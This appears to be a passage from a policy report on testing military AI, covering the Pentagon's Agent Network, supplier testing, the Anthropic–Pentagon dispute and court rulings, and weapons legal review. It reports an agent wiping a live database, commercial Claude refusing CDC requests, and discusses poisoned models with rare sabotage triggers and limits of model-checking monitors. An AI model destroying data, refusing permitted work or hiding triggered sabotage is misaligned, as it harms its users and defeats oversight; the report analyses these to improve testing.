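Richard and colleagues used public documents, so classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems. They also interviewed about a dozen people, whom they chose through personal relationships. They ran no tests of their own and mostly inferred the weaknesses from how agents and test methods work. Many of the remedies they discuss exist only in preprints. The study is a good guide to what testers should examine, but it can't show how often military agents fail.

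### Public results and Agent Network

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how well a named, current frontier model does military staff work. The Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government to GenAI.mil on 31 August 2026, but it does not appear to have published error rates for either.

The closest public figures are for general knowledge. Kane and Chaudhry report that on HalluLens, a benchmark for invented facts, frontier models gave false answers to about 27% to 85% of short factual questions, and made up answers about things that don't exist up to 94% of the time. They don't name the models or say when the tests were run, so the figures may describe models that suppliers have since replaced. An officer who gives the model the relevant documents would probably see lower error rates. Still, rates this high are a strong reason to measure a model's performance on the actual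 task before anyone relies on it.

The lack of evidence matters most for Agent Network, a set of agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options "within seconds". The Pentagon announced its launch on 25 June 2026 in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Its builders include Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, and the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America are partners. According to the Pentagon, the agents do not select or strike targets autonomously. Under the January strategy, the project's scope runs from planning campaigns to executing the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it.

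The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding, but gave no methods, pass marks or results. The strategy had called for initial demonstrations by 9 July. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the Pentagon had missed its deadline for its priority AI projects and had said nothing about their status. The Pentagon may have good tests that it keeps secret, and it has sound reasons not to reveal how it finds targets. But it could publish how many complete tasks the agents have attempted and what share they got right, which would not help an enemy much.

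Outside opinion on agents is divided. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026), Illia Pashkov, founder of SINT Labs, says he has watched agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon, but he also describes a company whose agent wiped a live database. Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, argues that a language model can do only a fixed amount of computation for each word or part of a word, so it must fail on tasks that need more. Working through more steps or using a tool such as a calculator can ease that limit, so his argument supports testing agents on realistically difficult tasks more than it supports ruling them out. A Pentagon intelligence security official told Defense One that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge.

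Army Cyber Command has described a more gradual approach. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October 2026 that people check the agents' work every day, retrain the agents when necessary and decide task by task what each may do alone (MeriTalk, *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*, 2026). This fits the idea of making one narrow claim at a time, but the command also needs to run regression tests after each retraining, before it gives an agent more freedom.

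## Who does the checking: developers, independent testers and safety research

Army Cyber Command can watch its agents every day because they run on its own networks. With most military AI, the developer knows far more about the system than the buyer does and has the most to lose from a bad test result.

### What sellers test and what they disclose

Before releasing a language model, an AI company typically scores it on benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and coding, tries to provoke harmful answers, and checks how well it follows instructions. The company then publishes a summary, often called a system card. A weapons maker tests its product on benches and ranges against its contract specification, and usually shows the results only to the customer. Both find many faults, but neither normally has the army's secret images, a captured enemy jammer or a unit of ordinary soldiers, so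 their results are weak evidence about performance in war.

Test results for one version of a model may not apply to another. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how versions of Claude differ. Anthropic trains the commercial version to follow human intentions, adds safeguards that can detect and sometimes block harmful use, and makes customers accept a usage policy. Claude Gov, the version for national security staff, has only a limited monitor, which records risk scores but can't intervene. In 2025 the commercial version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners dealt with the problem. An agency that had tested only Claude Gov might not have expected those refusals.

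A seller can also mislead a buyer with accurate numbers. Suppose a contractor tests software that finds launchers in pictures. Across eight sets of pictures, it finds 94%, 92%, 91%, 88%, 84%, 79%, 71% and 58% of the launchers, an average of 82%. In its brochure, the contractor reports only the three best results, which average 92%. The contractor chose which results to show and gets paid if they look good, so its conflict of interest also biases the judgment of a buyer who relies on the brochure.

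Impressive figures may omit what a buyer most needs to know. Anthropic said that some organisations in a trial of its cybersecurity model had reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws in four months. The organisations counted the flaws themselves, and Anthropic did not publish how serious they were or how many had been repaired, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026).

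An army can often check a seller's claim quite cheaply. If a contractor claims its software finds 95% of launchers, the army could try it on 100 launchers in new, unrelated pictures and reject the claim if it misses ten or more. This test would have about a 94% chance of rejecting software that really finds only 85% of launchers, and about a 3% chance of wrongly rejecting software that does find 95%.

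Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon instead relies on suppliers' benchmarks, under what they call a "rent-a-bench" model. But Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, said in a court declaration that cloud companies and the Pentagon test each new Claude model before approving it for operations. By his account, they give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with baselines and human responses. He said Anthropic neither performs nor supervises these evaluations. Ramasamy had a reason to describe the testing as thorough, because he wanted to show that the Pentagon could detect tampering. But the Pentagon did not rebut his account and relied on it in its own argument. Both descriptions could be accurate if the Pentagon runs its own checks but depends on suppliers for many of the methods. Without published pass marks or results, outsiders can't tell how demanding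 the checks are.

### What the contract must secure

A tester has little power to demand anything from a supplier once the government has signed the contract. The buyer should therefore secure four things in advance:

| What the contract secures | What testers can do with it |
|---|---|
| Access to the exact version that soldiers will use | Run it thousands of times on questions the seller has never seen |
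| Test data, and rights to data recorded in service | Look for leakage and build new tests from real missions |
| Notice of every change, with the old version kept available | Rerun earlier tests and go back if the new version is worse |
| Logs of inputs, answers and actions | Find out which step failed after an accident |

According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon often can't train AI on data from its own operations because its contracts with suppliers don't secure the right to do so. If the launcher drone records 500 false alarms in its first month of war, the army may be unable to use the recordings to improve the software, even if it owns the drones.

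Notice of changes matters most when a supplier runs a model on its own computers, because the supplier could replace the model overnight. But Ramasamy declared that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down Claude once it is deployed on the Pentagon's systems, and that each new version has to replace the old one completely. Each replacement is a natural time for testers to repeat their tests. Anthropic also can't see the Pentagon's prompts. This protects secrets, but only the Pentagon or its contractors can then collect the logs needed to investigate a mistake.

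Suppliers have good reasons to resist some of these demands, because a frontier model is extremely valuable to a thief and its training data may contain trade secrets. The two sides could agree to let government testers examine the most sensitive material at the supplier's site. Testers should still choose the questions and keep the results, or the supplier will again decide what the buyer learns.

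### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

Contracts can also limit what a buyer does with a model, and in 2026 such limits led to a bitter public dispute. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this time Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon did not regard these limits as a security risk.

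In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft terms for three months. In January, Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

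Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave different reasons for the two limits. He opposed mass domestic surveillance mainly as a danger to liberty, and fully autonomous weapons largely on engineering grounds. He did not object to partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that today's frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make such systems more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

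The Pentagon argued that the government, not a supplier, should decide how to use a lawful tool. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier would hold a veto over his department. Michael later told the court that, in December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to request an exception to a limit. If his account is right, the objection was serious, because a commander under attack can't wait for a company to answer the phone. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, published by the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, similarly objects to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

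Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned how the military used Claude during an operation. The executive took no further action, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object to that use.

The two sides were partly addressing different questions. A model can perform badly at a use that is lawful in principle, so the Pentagon's promise to obey the law did not address Amodei's point about reliability. But his point did not establish that a company should make the final decision. Neither side appears to have published a measured failure rate for Claude in an autonomous weapon, though Anthropic could have released the tests behind its judgement and the Pentagon could have responded with its own.

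Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. He warned that he would otherwise declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger and the second treated it as essential. Fortune (2026) reported that, in the last days of the talks, Anthropic said new contract language from the Pentagon had made "virtually no progress" on the two limits.

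On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, which he accused of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, relying on a four-page memorandum in which Michael called AI models "acutely vulnerable to manipulation". The next day Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

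### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. As Anthropic (2026) explained in a brief, a federal district court in California could hear the challenge to his use of one law, while the challenge to his use of the other went straight to the appeals court in Washington, D.C.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. The law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system. She held that this definition covers hidden attacks, not a company's open insistence on contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

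The Pentagon's account of the danger also changed. On 17 March, Michael told the court that Anthropic would probably alter Claude or even shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, after Anthropic described how deployment works, he mentioned only the danger of future updates. The Pentagon eventually conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued that it could not trust the company. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that Michael's office assessed the risk while he was negotiating with Anthropic, although Pentagon regulations assign that assessment to the under secretary for intelligence.

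The appeals court reached the opposite result under the other law. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed one company's financial losses against court interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to block tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that this law applies to a supplier's conduct regardless of its motives. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She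 did not think the law covers a contractor that enforces its restrictions honestly and openly, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

Testing could have answered part of the question that divided the judges. The majority relied on Anthropic's admission that it trains restrictions into Claude. Lin found that the limits on military use were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Testers could ask Claude Gov to perform a task the Pentagon needs, such as ranking targets from a sensor feed. If it accepted in all 299 independent trials, they could be 95% confident that it refuses such requests less than 1% of the time.

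Deliberate sabotage is much harder to detect, as it is with corrupted training pictures. If a phrase that triggers bad advice occurs in one request in a million, a test with 20,000 ordinary requests has only a 2% chance of including it. Michael's concern about a poisoned update is therefore technically sound, and the testing Ramasamy described could not rule it out. But testing could not rule out sabotage in any other supplier's model either, as the Pentagon's concession implies. Banning one company does little about this danger unless there is real evidence that it is more likely than others to sabotage its model.

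Some observers may worry that the ban discourages suppliers from disclosing weaknesses. Amodei's emails to the Pentagon had discussed Claude's "edge cases, and failure modes", which testers want to hear about from a developer. The Pentagon could reply that it objected to the restrictions, not to the warnings. A contract could separate warnings from restrictions by requiring suppliers to disclose known failures to both the government and independent testers, and letting the government decide what to do about them.

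### Where the dispute stands

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach any contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, but that is a small number of cases on which to base a prediction.

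For now, the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The military kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed. On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon was not using it for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He also said that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are broader than the two limits in the court record, but he may have meant older terms that Anthropic had already offered to drop.

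The ban does not cover the whole government. According to unwire.hk, by 1 December vetted cybersecurity teams in the US public sector could use Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 on an Amazon cloud service for government customers.

### What other suppliers allow

Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns. Yet OpenAI now publishes limits that look similar. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes principles that OpenAI issued on 8 July, which cover its existing contracts with the Pentagon:

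| Use | Anthropic's position in the dispute | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance at home | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Autonomous weapons | Lethal autonomous warfare prohibited | Directing autonomous weapons systems prohibited |
| High-stakes automated decisions | Not one of the two limits it kept | Prohibited |

OpenAI's written list of prohibited uses is longer than the one that got Anthropic banned. The wording may explain some of the difference. For example, a model that chooses a search area for an autonomous drone might not count as "directing" the drone, and a list of prohibited uses doesn't settle who decides such cases. In a leaked memo, Amodei called the safeguards that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater". He runs a competitor that had just lost the Pentagon's business, so his opinion isn't independent evidence.

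OpenAI's terms also seem to conflict with the presidential memorandum of June 2026, which Kane and Chaudhry write requires the government to end contracts with companies that limit how the Pentagon may use their technology. If they are right, officials either don't regard OpenAI's terms as a real constraint or are treating two suppliers differently.

Letting companies set these limits has drawbacks, because voters can't remove a chief executive and a company can change its terms when its interests change. OpenAI itself said in a statement that companies should help inform such decisions, "not make them alone". Kane and Chaudhry also see delegating them to companies as a problem, but they argue that the Pentagon's claim to be the only judge of proper use is less convincing while it can't properly test what it buys.

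### Who is left to test independently

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation should be the strongest check on both suppliers and programme offices. Hegseth's order of May 2025 cut the director's office from about 94 government employees to 46 posts (30 civilian, 15 military and one senior leader). Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that no law required. The office had seven days to make the change, according to Kane and Chaudhry, which is very little time to distinguish redundant work from useful work that a programme finds inconvenient.

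The office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. Those programmes still have to be tested, and the armed services' own test agencies can run the trials. But a service that badly wants a new drone will also control the people who judge it, and no independent Pentagon official has to approve the test plan. Kane and Chaudhry add that the office hasn't adapted its methods to general-purpose models.

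In practice, a small team within the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office has become responsible for AI. It began to write clearer testing procedures in spring 2026, then lost staff to a resignation scheme and an order to return to the office. Kane and Chaudhry conclude that nobody in the Pentagon can independently evaluate generative AI on the scale it needs. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, so he has a point of view. But in the October 2026 review by government auditors, three of ten officials didn't know whether anyone would monitor their systems, which also suggests that responsibility is unclear.

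Congress used the defence authorization act for 2026 to try to fill some of the gaps. The act provided for a sandbox (an isolated set of computers on which testers can try software without endangering real networks), a team from across the Pentagon to evaluate models, and a committee to assign responsibility for AI oversight. By August 2026 the deadlines for all three had passed and the Pentagon had set up none of them, according to Kane and Chaudhry.

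They want Congress to pay for independent testing at universities and federally funded research centres, and name MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already evaluate classified systems. The proposal is sensible because these centres have engineers whom the Pentagon would struggle to hire. But the centres would not be fully independent if the office whose programme they criticised also decided whether to renew their contracts. Congress could reduce this dependence by funding them for several years at a time and requiring them to report to it directly.

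OpenAI also supports federal testing of advanced models and annual independent audits, according to Broadband Breakfast. A national test centre could check for general problems, such as invented facts, once for all customers, which would leave military testers more time for targeting and jamming. Military testers would still be needed because a civilian centre won't normally have the Pentagon's classified operational data.

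### The research that testing depends on

More testers wouldn't solve every problem, because nobody yet has a good test for some important questions. Researchers are working on four of them.

**Robustness.** In a method called randomized smoothing, the software adds random noise to a picture thousands of times, classifies every noisy copy and takes the most common answer. The more the copies agree, the larger the change to the picture that provably can't alter the answer. The guaranteed distance is

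*R* = *σ* × *z*(*p*),

where *σ* is the strength of the noise, *p* is the share of noisy copies that receive the winning answer, and *z* converts that share into standard deviations, as it did for the operators' scores. Suppose pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), *σ* is 0.5 and 99% of the copies come back as "launcher". Then *R* is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

For a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels, this guarantee covers a change of about three shades out of 256 in every pixel, or one pixel turned from black to white, but not two. An enemy can change hundreds of pixels with paint. Until researchers can prove something about changes that large, testers can report which disguises they tried but can't measure how close the model is to failing against one they didn't try.

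Conformal prediction lets a model give several possible answers when it is uncertain. Developers take 999 labelled pictures that they did not use in training and use the model's output to score how unusual the correct label is for each. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the 950th as a cutoff. For a new picture, the model lists every label that scores below the cutoff. The list will contain the right label at least 95% of the time on average, even if the model is poor, but a poor model will produce long lists. If the list reads "launcher or lorry", the drone can refer the picture to an operator for another look.

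The guarantee holds only if new pictures come from the same source as the 999, which is not the case in war. Researchers are therefore trying to detect changes in the source or adjust for them. Without reliable methods for doing so, a commander who knows how often the drone was right when it was confident last month cannot tell whether that rate still holds after a snowfall.

Engineers can sometimes calculate every position that a learned controller could steer an aircraft into, starting from a range of positions and winds. If none of those positions is dangerous, they have proved that the controller is safe under all those conditions, which no number of test flights could do. Exact calculation is usually too hard, so they use a slightly larger range that is certain to contain the true one. If each step of the calculation makes the range 10% wider than necessary, a range of 10 metres grows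 to 67 metres after 20 steps. The calculation may then include a crash that could never happen, and the proof fails even though the controller is safe.

Such proofs work best for a few measurable quantities, such as height and speed. They are much harder to produce for a drone that steers by camera, because nobody can write an exact mathematical definition of a picture that contains a launcher. If this research stalls, engineers will still have to rely on simple monitors and on flight tests that cover only a small part of what the controller might do.

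When a system works faster than people can read, a second model could check the first and pass doubtful cases to a person. If each model misses one bad target in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in 100. But if the second model also misses half of the bad targets that the first misses, both will miss one in 20. Two models trained on similar data may well share mistakes, so testers need to plant known errors and count how many get past both. This is harder for a campaign plan, because experts may not agree on what counts as an error.

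DARPA has funded work on several of these problems. Its Assured Autonomy programme studied proofs and safety monitors for machines that learn, and its GARD programme looked for defences against deliberate deception. Newer programmes include AI Quantified, which seeks mathematical ways to predict when a model will work, and SABER, which is meant to build a red team for AI in battlefield systems. None of this work appears to have produced a general method for certifying a targeting model for war, which is a reason to keep funding it without making every fielding decision wait for it.

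### The planned test range

The June 2026 memorandum makes assurance, meaning that AI should be reliable, robust and controllable, one of its four main aims. The White House required the government to research AI and planned an AI test range. It also ordered standard testing methods, a plan for computing power and a reserve of outside experts. But Kane and Chaudhry point out that the White House didn't say which office is responsible for assurance or direct any money to that work, and they call these plans aspirational until Congress funds them.

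A shared test range could save much duplicated work. Each service now has to find its own test images, jammers and opposing forces, and a small company may have no access to any of them. The range could keep a secret set of images and test several suppliers' models on the same task under the same conditions. To be useful for targeting, it would also need ordinary operators.

Its managers would have to guard against becoming part of the sales process. Suppliers who can retake the test as often as they like will gradually tune their models to it, so the managers could limit the number of attempts, replace some of the test material each year and record every failed attempt, including those by companies that later pass. They should also be able to refuse demonstrations meant mainly to impress visitors.

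## Legal review and the decision to field

When the trials end, the army has thousands of results and an assurance case for the launcher drone. Lawyers then determine whether forces may lawfully use the drone, and officials decide whether to field it. Few of them watched the trials, so they depend on what the testers recorded and on how much of it they receive from the programme office, whose manager is keen to deliver the drone.

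### What a weapons lawyer needs from the testers

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires parties to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon's own rules require weapons reviews. Under Pentagon Directive 3000.09, each armed service must have lawyers check whether any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon it intends to buy or modify complies with domestic and international law, above all the law of war.

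Lawyers can answer some questions without testing the software, such as whether a treaty bans the type of weapon, as one bans blinding lasers, or whether the warhead causes unnecessary suffering. The harder questions concern distinction, the duty to direct attacks only at military targets. A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if its users can't aim it at a particular military target or can't limit its effects as the law requires. Commanders must also judge, for each attack, whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. An autonomous weapon selects its target after the commander has made that judgement, so lawyers need to know whether a commander can predict the weapon's behaviour well enough to judge the harm.

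| What the lawyer asks | Test results that help to answer it |
|---|---|
| Can users aim it at a particular military target? | How often it attacks ordinary vehicles, by terrain and with decoys present |
| Can they limit its effects? | Where the warhead lands, how far fragments travel, how often the drone leaves its search area |
| Can a commander predict the civilian harm? | Error rates for the places where the army plans to use it, and how uncertain they are |
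| Can someone stop an attack that would now be unlawful? | Abort trials, including trials with a jammed radio link |

The lawyer cares more about wrong attacks than about launchers the drone misses, which matter most to the army's buyers but are rarely a legal problem. An overall rate of wrong attacks may not be enough for the lawyer. If testers flew only 50 independent passes over town traffic and saw no wrong attack, they can rule out only rates above about 6% in towns.

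No treaty sets a maximum error rate, so the lawyer has to consider the test results together with the intended use. Suppose a version of the drone attacks launchers by itself. It attacks 80% of the launchers it passes and 0.1% of the ordinary vehicles. In a stretch of desert with five launchers and 20 ordinary vehicles, a group of these drones would attack, on average, four launchers and 0.02 ordinary vehicles, or one ordinary vehicle for every 200 launchers. At the edge of a city with one launcher and 5,000 ordinary vehicles, they would attack about six ordinary vehicles for each launcher. A lawyer could reasonably approve the software for use in the desert but refuse to approve the same software for the city.

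The useful result of a weapons review is therefore often conditional approval. The operating manual and the training course have to include the conditions so that they reach the people who plan missions. Otherwise, a commander may hear only that the lawyers have cleared the drone.

A weapons review also can't prevent a lawful weapon from hitting the wrong building. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (2026) reports that early in the war with Iran, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that was labelled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. A lawyer reviewing the missile would have found nothing wrong with it. Article 36 also covers any new "means or method of warfare", which could include a targeting tool, but states have not settled how far it applies to such tools. The Pentagon's directive requires legal reviews only for weapon systems.

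### When a change calls for a new review

A lawyer usually needs to review an artillery shell only once, because next year's shells will behave like this year's. A retrained model, however, may behave differently from the version the lawyer reviewed. Suppose the old version of the launcher software wrongly flagged 100 of 10,000 ordinary vehicles, including two buses, and the new version wrongly flags only 80, including 15 buses. The engineers would report an improvement, but the lawyer might conclude that the drone has become more dangerous to civilians.

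The Pentagon requires legal reviews of modifications, but the directive does not define how large a modification must be to need one. It makes more sense to define a significant change by what the weapon does than by how many lines of code changed, which would be a poor guide to the effects of retraining. The lawyers and testers could agree in advance that a new version needs only a short confirmation if it has the same targets and terrain and makes no more errors of any serious kind than the last version on a fixed set of test scenes. Any other version would go back for a full review.

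Legal review before fielding fails for a weapon that keeps learning during a mission, because reviewers can't examine a version that doesn't exist yet. The army should freeze the model before fielding the weapon unless it can prove limits on what the weapon may learn.

### The senior review

Directive 3000.09 adds two reviews by senior officials for some autonomous weapons. Before formal development begins, three people must approve the weapon: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. The same officials must approve it again before fielding, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

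| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | The system, tactics and training have been shown to allow it |
| Testing | Plans exist for tests under realistic conditions | Testers have assessed the weapon under such conditions, including enemy action |
| Failures | The design makes them rarer and less harmful | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in data, surroundings and use |
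| Correction | Not on the list | Tests have shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have finished a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished the full review |

To pass the early review, the design must also keep each attack within the time and area the commander intended. If the weapon can't, it must stop or prompt the operator for input.

A review before development makes sense because changing a design on paper costs little. By the time of the fielding review, the Pentagon may have spent years and billions of dollars on the weapon, which makes refusing approval much harder. The wording also gives the officials little guidance on how to handle a bad result. They must verify that tests "assess" the weapon's performance to a degree that fits the consequences of an unintended engagement, but the list has no pass mark for performance or training, so a drone that did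 poorly in thorough trials could still meet the testing requirement.

The directive exempts four groups of weapons:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, provided an operator supervises them and they attack equipment rather than people;
- similar supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels;
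- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

A new version of an approved weapon needs another senior review only if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ enough to put it outside the earlier approval.

### Two invented weapons

A gun battery protecting an airbase from drones might choose which drones to shoot during a mass attack, while an operator watches and can stop it. The directive's flow chart first separates out weapons that are only semi-autonomous or already have approval. The battery is neither, but it is exempt from specific approval because it is supervised and attacks equipment to defend a base with people on it. The programme office should record this conclusion before development and again before fielding. The battery still has to pass its trials and a legal review. If a commander later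 wanted it to fire on the people launching the drones, the commander would need specific approval.

The launcher drone is exempt as long as an operator chooses every target. If the contractor adds a mode in which the drone attacks launchers without an operator's approval when jamming cuts the radio link, the answer to every question on the chart becomes no. The drone is no longer only semi-autonomous, it seeks out launchers rather than defending anything, and it carries explosives. It therefore needs both senior reviews, even if units expect to use the new mode once a year. Adding the mode later as a software update would require the same approvals, as does any modification that makes a weapon autonomous.

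An exempt weapon can still be unsafe. A Patriot battery defending a base against missiles would probably qualify for an exemption, despite the shootdowns of 2003. The exemption makes sense because such weapons face attacks too fast for people to handle shot by shot, and armed forces have used them for decades. But it makes the ordinary trials and the legal review more important. The service that wants the weapon also has considerable influence over whether it counts as exempt. A Pentagon working group can advise, but only when a service or agency asks.

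Little public evidence shows how well the senior review works. In 2019, seven years after the Pentagon created the review, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Either no programme had the combination of autonomy and lethality that triggers the review, or those that did had received waivers. Officials had hardly used the review by then, so it can't have held back American weapons much, despite what its critics say.

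### Who may waive the senior review

In cases of urgent military need, any official who takes part in the reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review and its checklist. The directive's separate sections on testing, operator training and legal review contain no such exception, so a programme that receives a waiver still has to do that work.

Congress has since required the Pentagon to tell the congressional defence committees about any waiver under the directive within 30 days, according to a draft summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reasons for the waiver and state how long it should last. This is a modest safeguard, because the weapon may already be in use when the notice arrives.

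### The pressure on these gates in 2026

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by law, including those on testing. The board can therefore waive most of the testing rules for military AI, since Directive 3000.09 and the operational testing manual are department policy. It can't waive the law of war, or the federal law that requires operational tests before the largest weapons programmes enter full production. It is less clear whether the board can waive the senior review, because the directive gives that power to the deputy secretary. If it can, the Pentagon might argue that such a waiver was not issued "under" the directive and so need not be reported to Congress. Hegseth could close this gap by ordering the board to report its waivers in the same way as those issued under the directive.

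The directive is also due to change, because the White House memorandum of 5 June ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and then review it every year. The memorandum tells agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also requires "rigorous" measures, including testing, to make sure that AI systems are reliable. The new text could therefore be looser or stricter, depending on which barriers the Pentagon considers unnecessary.

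A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, sent Hegseth six questions about the revision. He asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire, including cases that follow from a targeting tool's recommendation, and how it would protect civilians in countries that host US forces. He also asked whether the Pentagon briefs those countries about autonomous weapons on their territory, and who is responsible for limiting civilian harm. His most original concern was that an adversary might deliberately trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing allies or civilians so that the host government would expel American forces. He gave no example, but the scenario is plausible, and red teams could add it to their tests.

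Gallego wanted answers by 26 June. Before that date, NOTUS reported that he had received no reply. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive's 2023 text does not require this, since it allows weapons that attack without a person approving each shot.

Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version of the directive at the Pentagon, told NOTUS that he was less concerned about an update because he trusts the military to put reliability first. He said the current text was meant to adapt to new technology, and he thought Congress could do more good by writing into law the human role in decisions about force.

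A Senate committee has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). NOTUS reports that the Senate's defence bill would turn some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law, and would make the Pentagon report incidents and share details of its safety testing with Congress. The bill would also forbid forces to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase it doesn't define. It had not reached the Senate floor in June. If it passes, the Barrier Removal Board won't be able to waive its testing rules, because they will be law.

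The deadline passed in September, and as of 4 December 2026 there was no public report that the Pentagon had issued a revised directive. The 2023 version presumably still applies. When a revision appears, the passages to read first are the four exemptions, the list for the fielding review and the waiver clause. A small change to these, such as dropping the word "supervised" from an exemption, could exempt more weapons from review than a new preamble about speed would.

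### The counter-drone memorandum

Hegseth's memorandum of 28 September on defences against drones is especially important for bases. Many of their defences are exempt from the senior review, so the safety and legal reviews are the main checks. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, which reprints the Pentagon's announcement, lists the main changes. Lawyers should generally finish a review within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. Services may not repeat a safety review of the same system in the same configuration and for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. If an authority hasn't acted on a request within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office.

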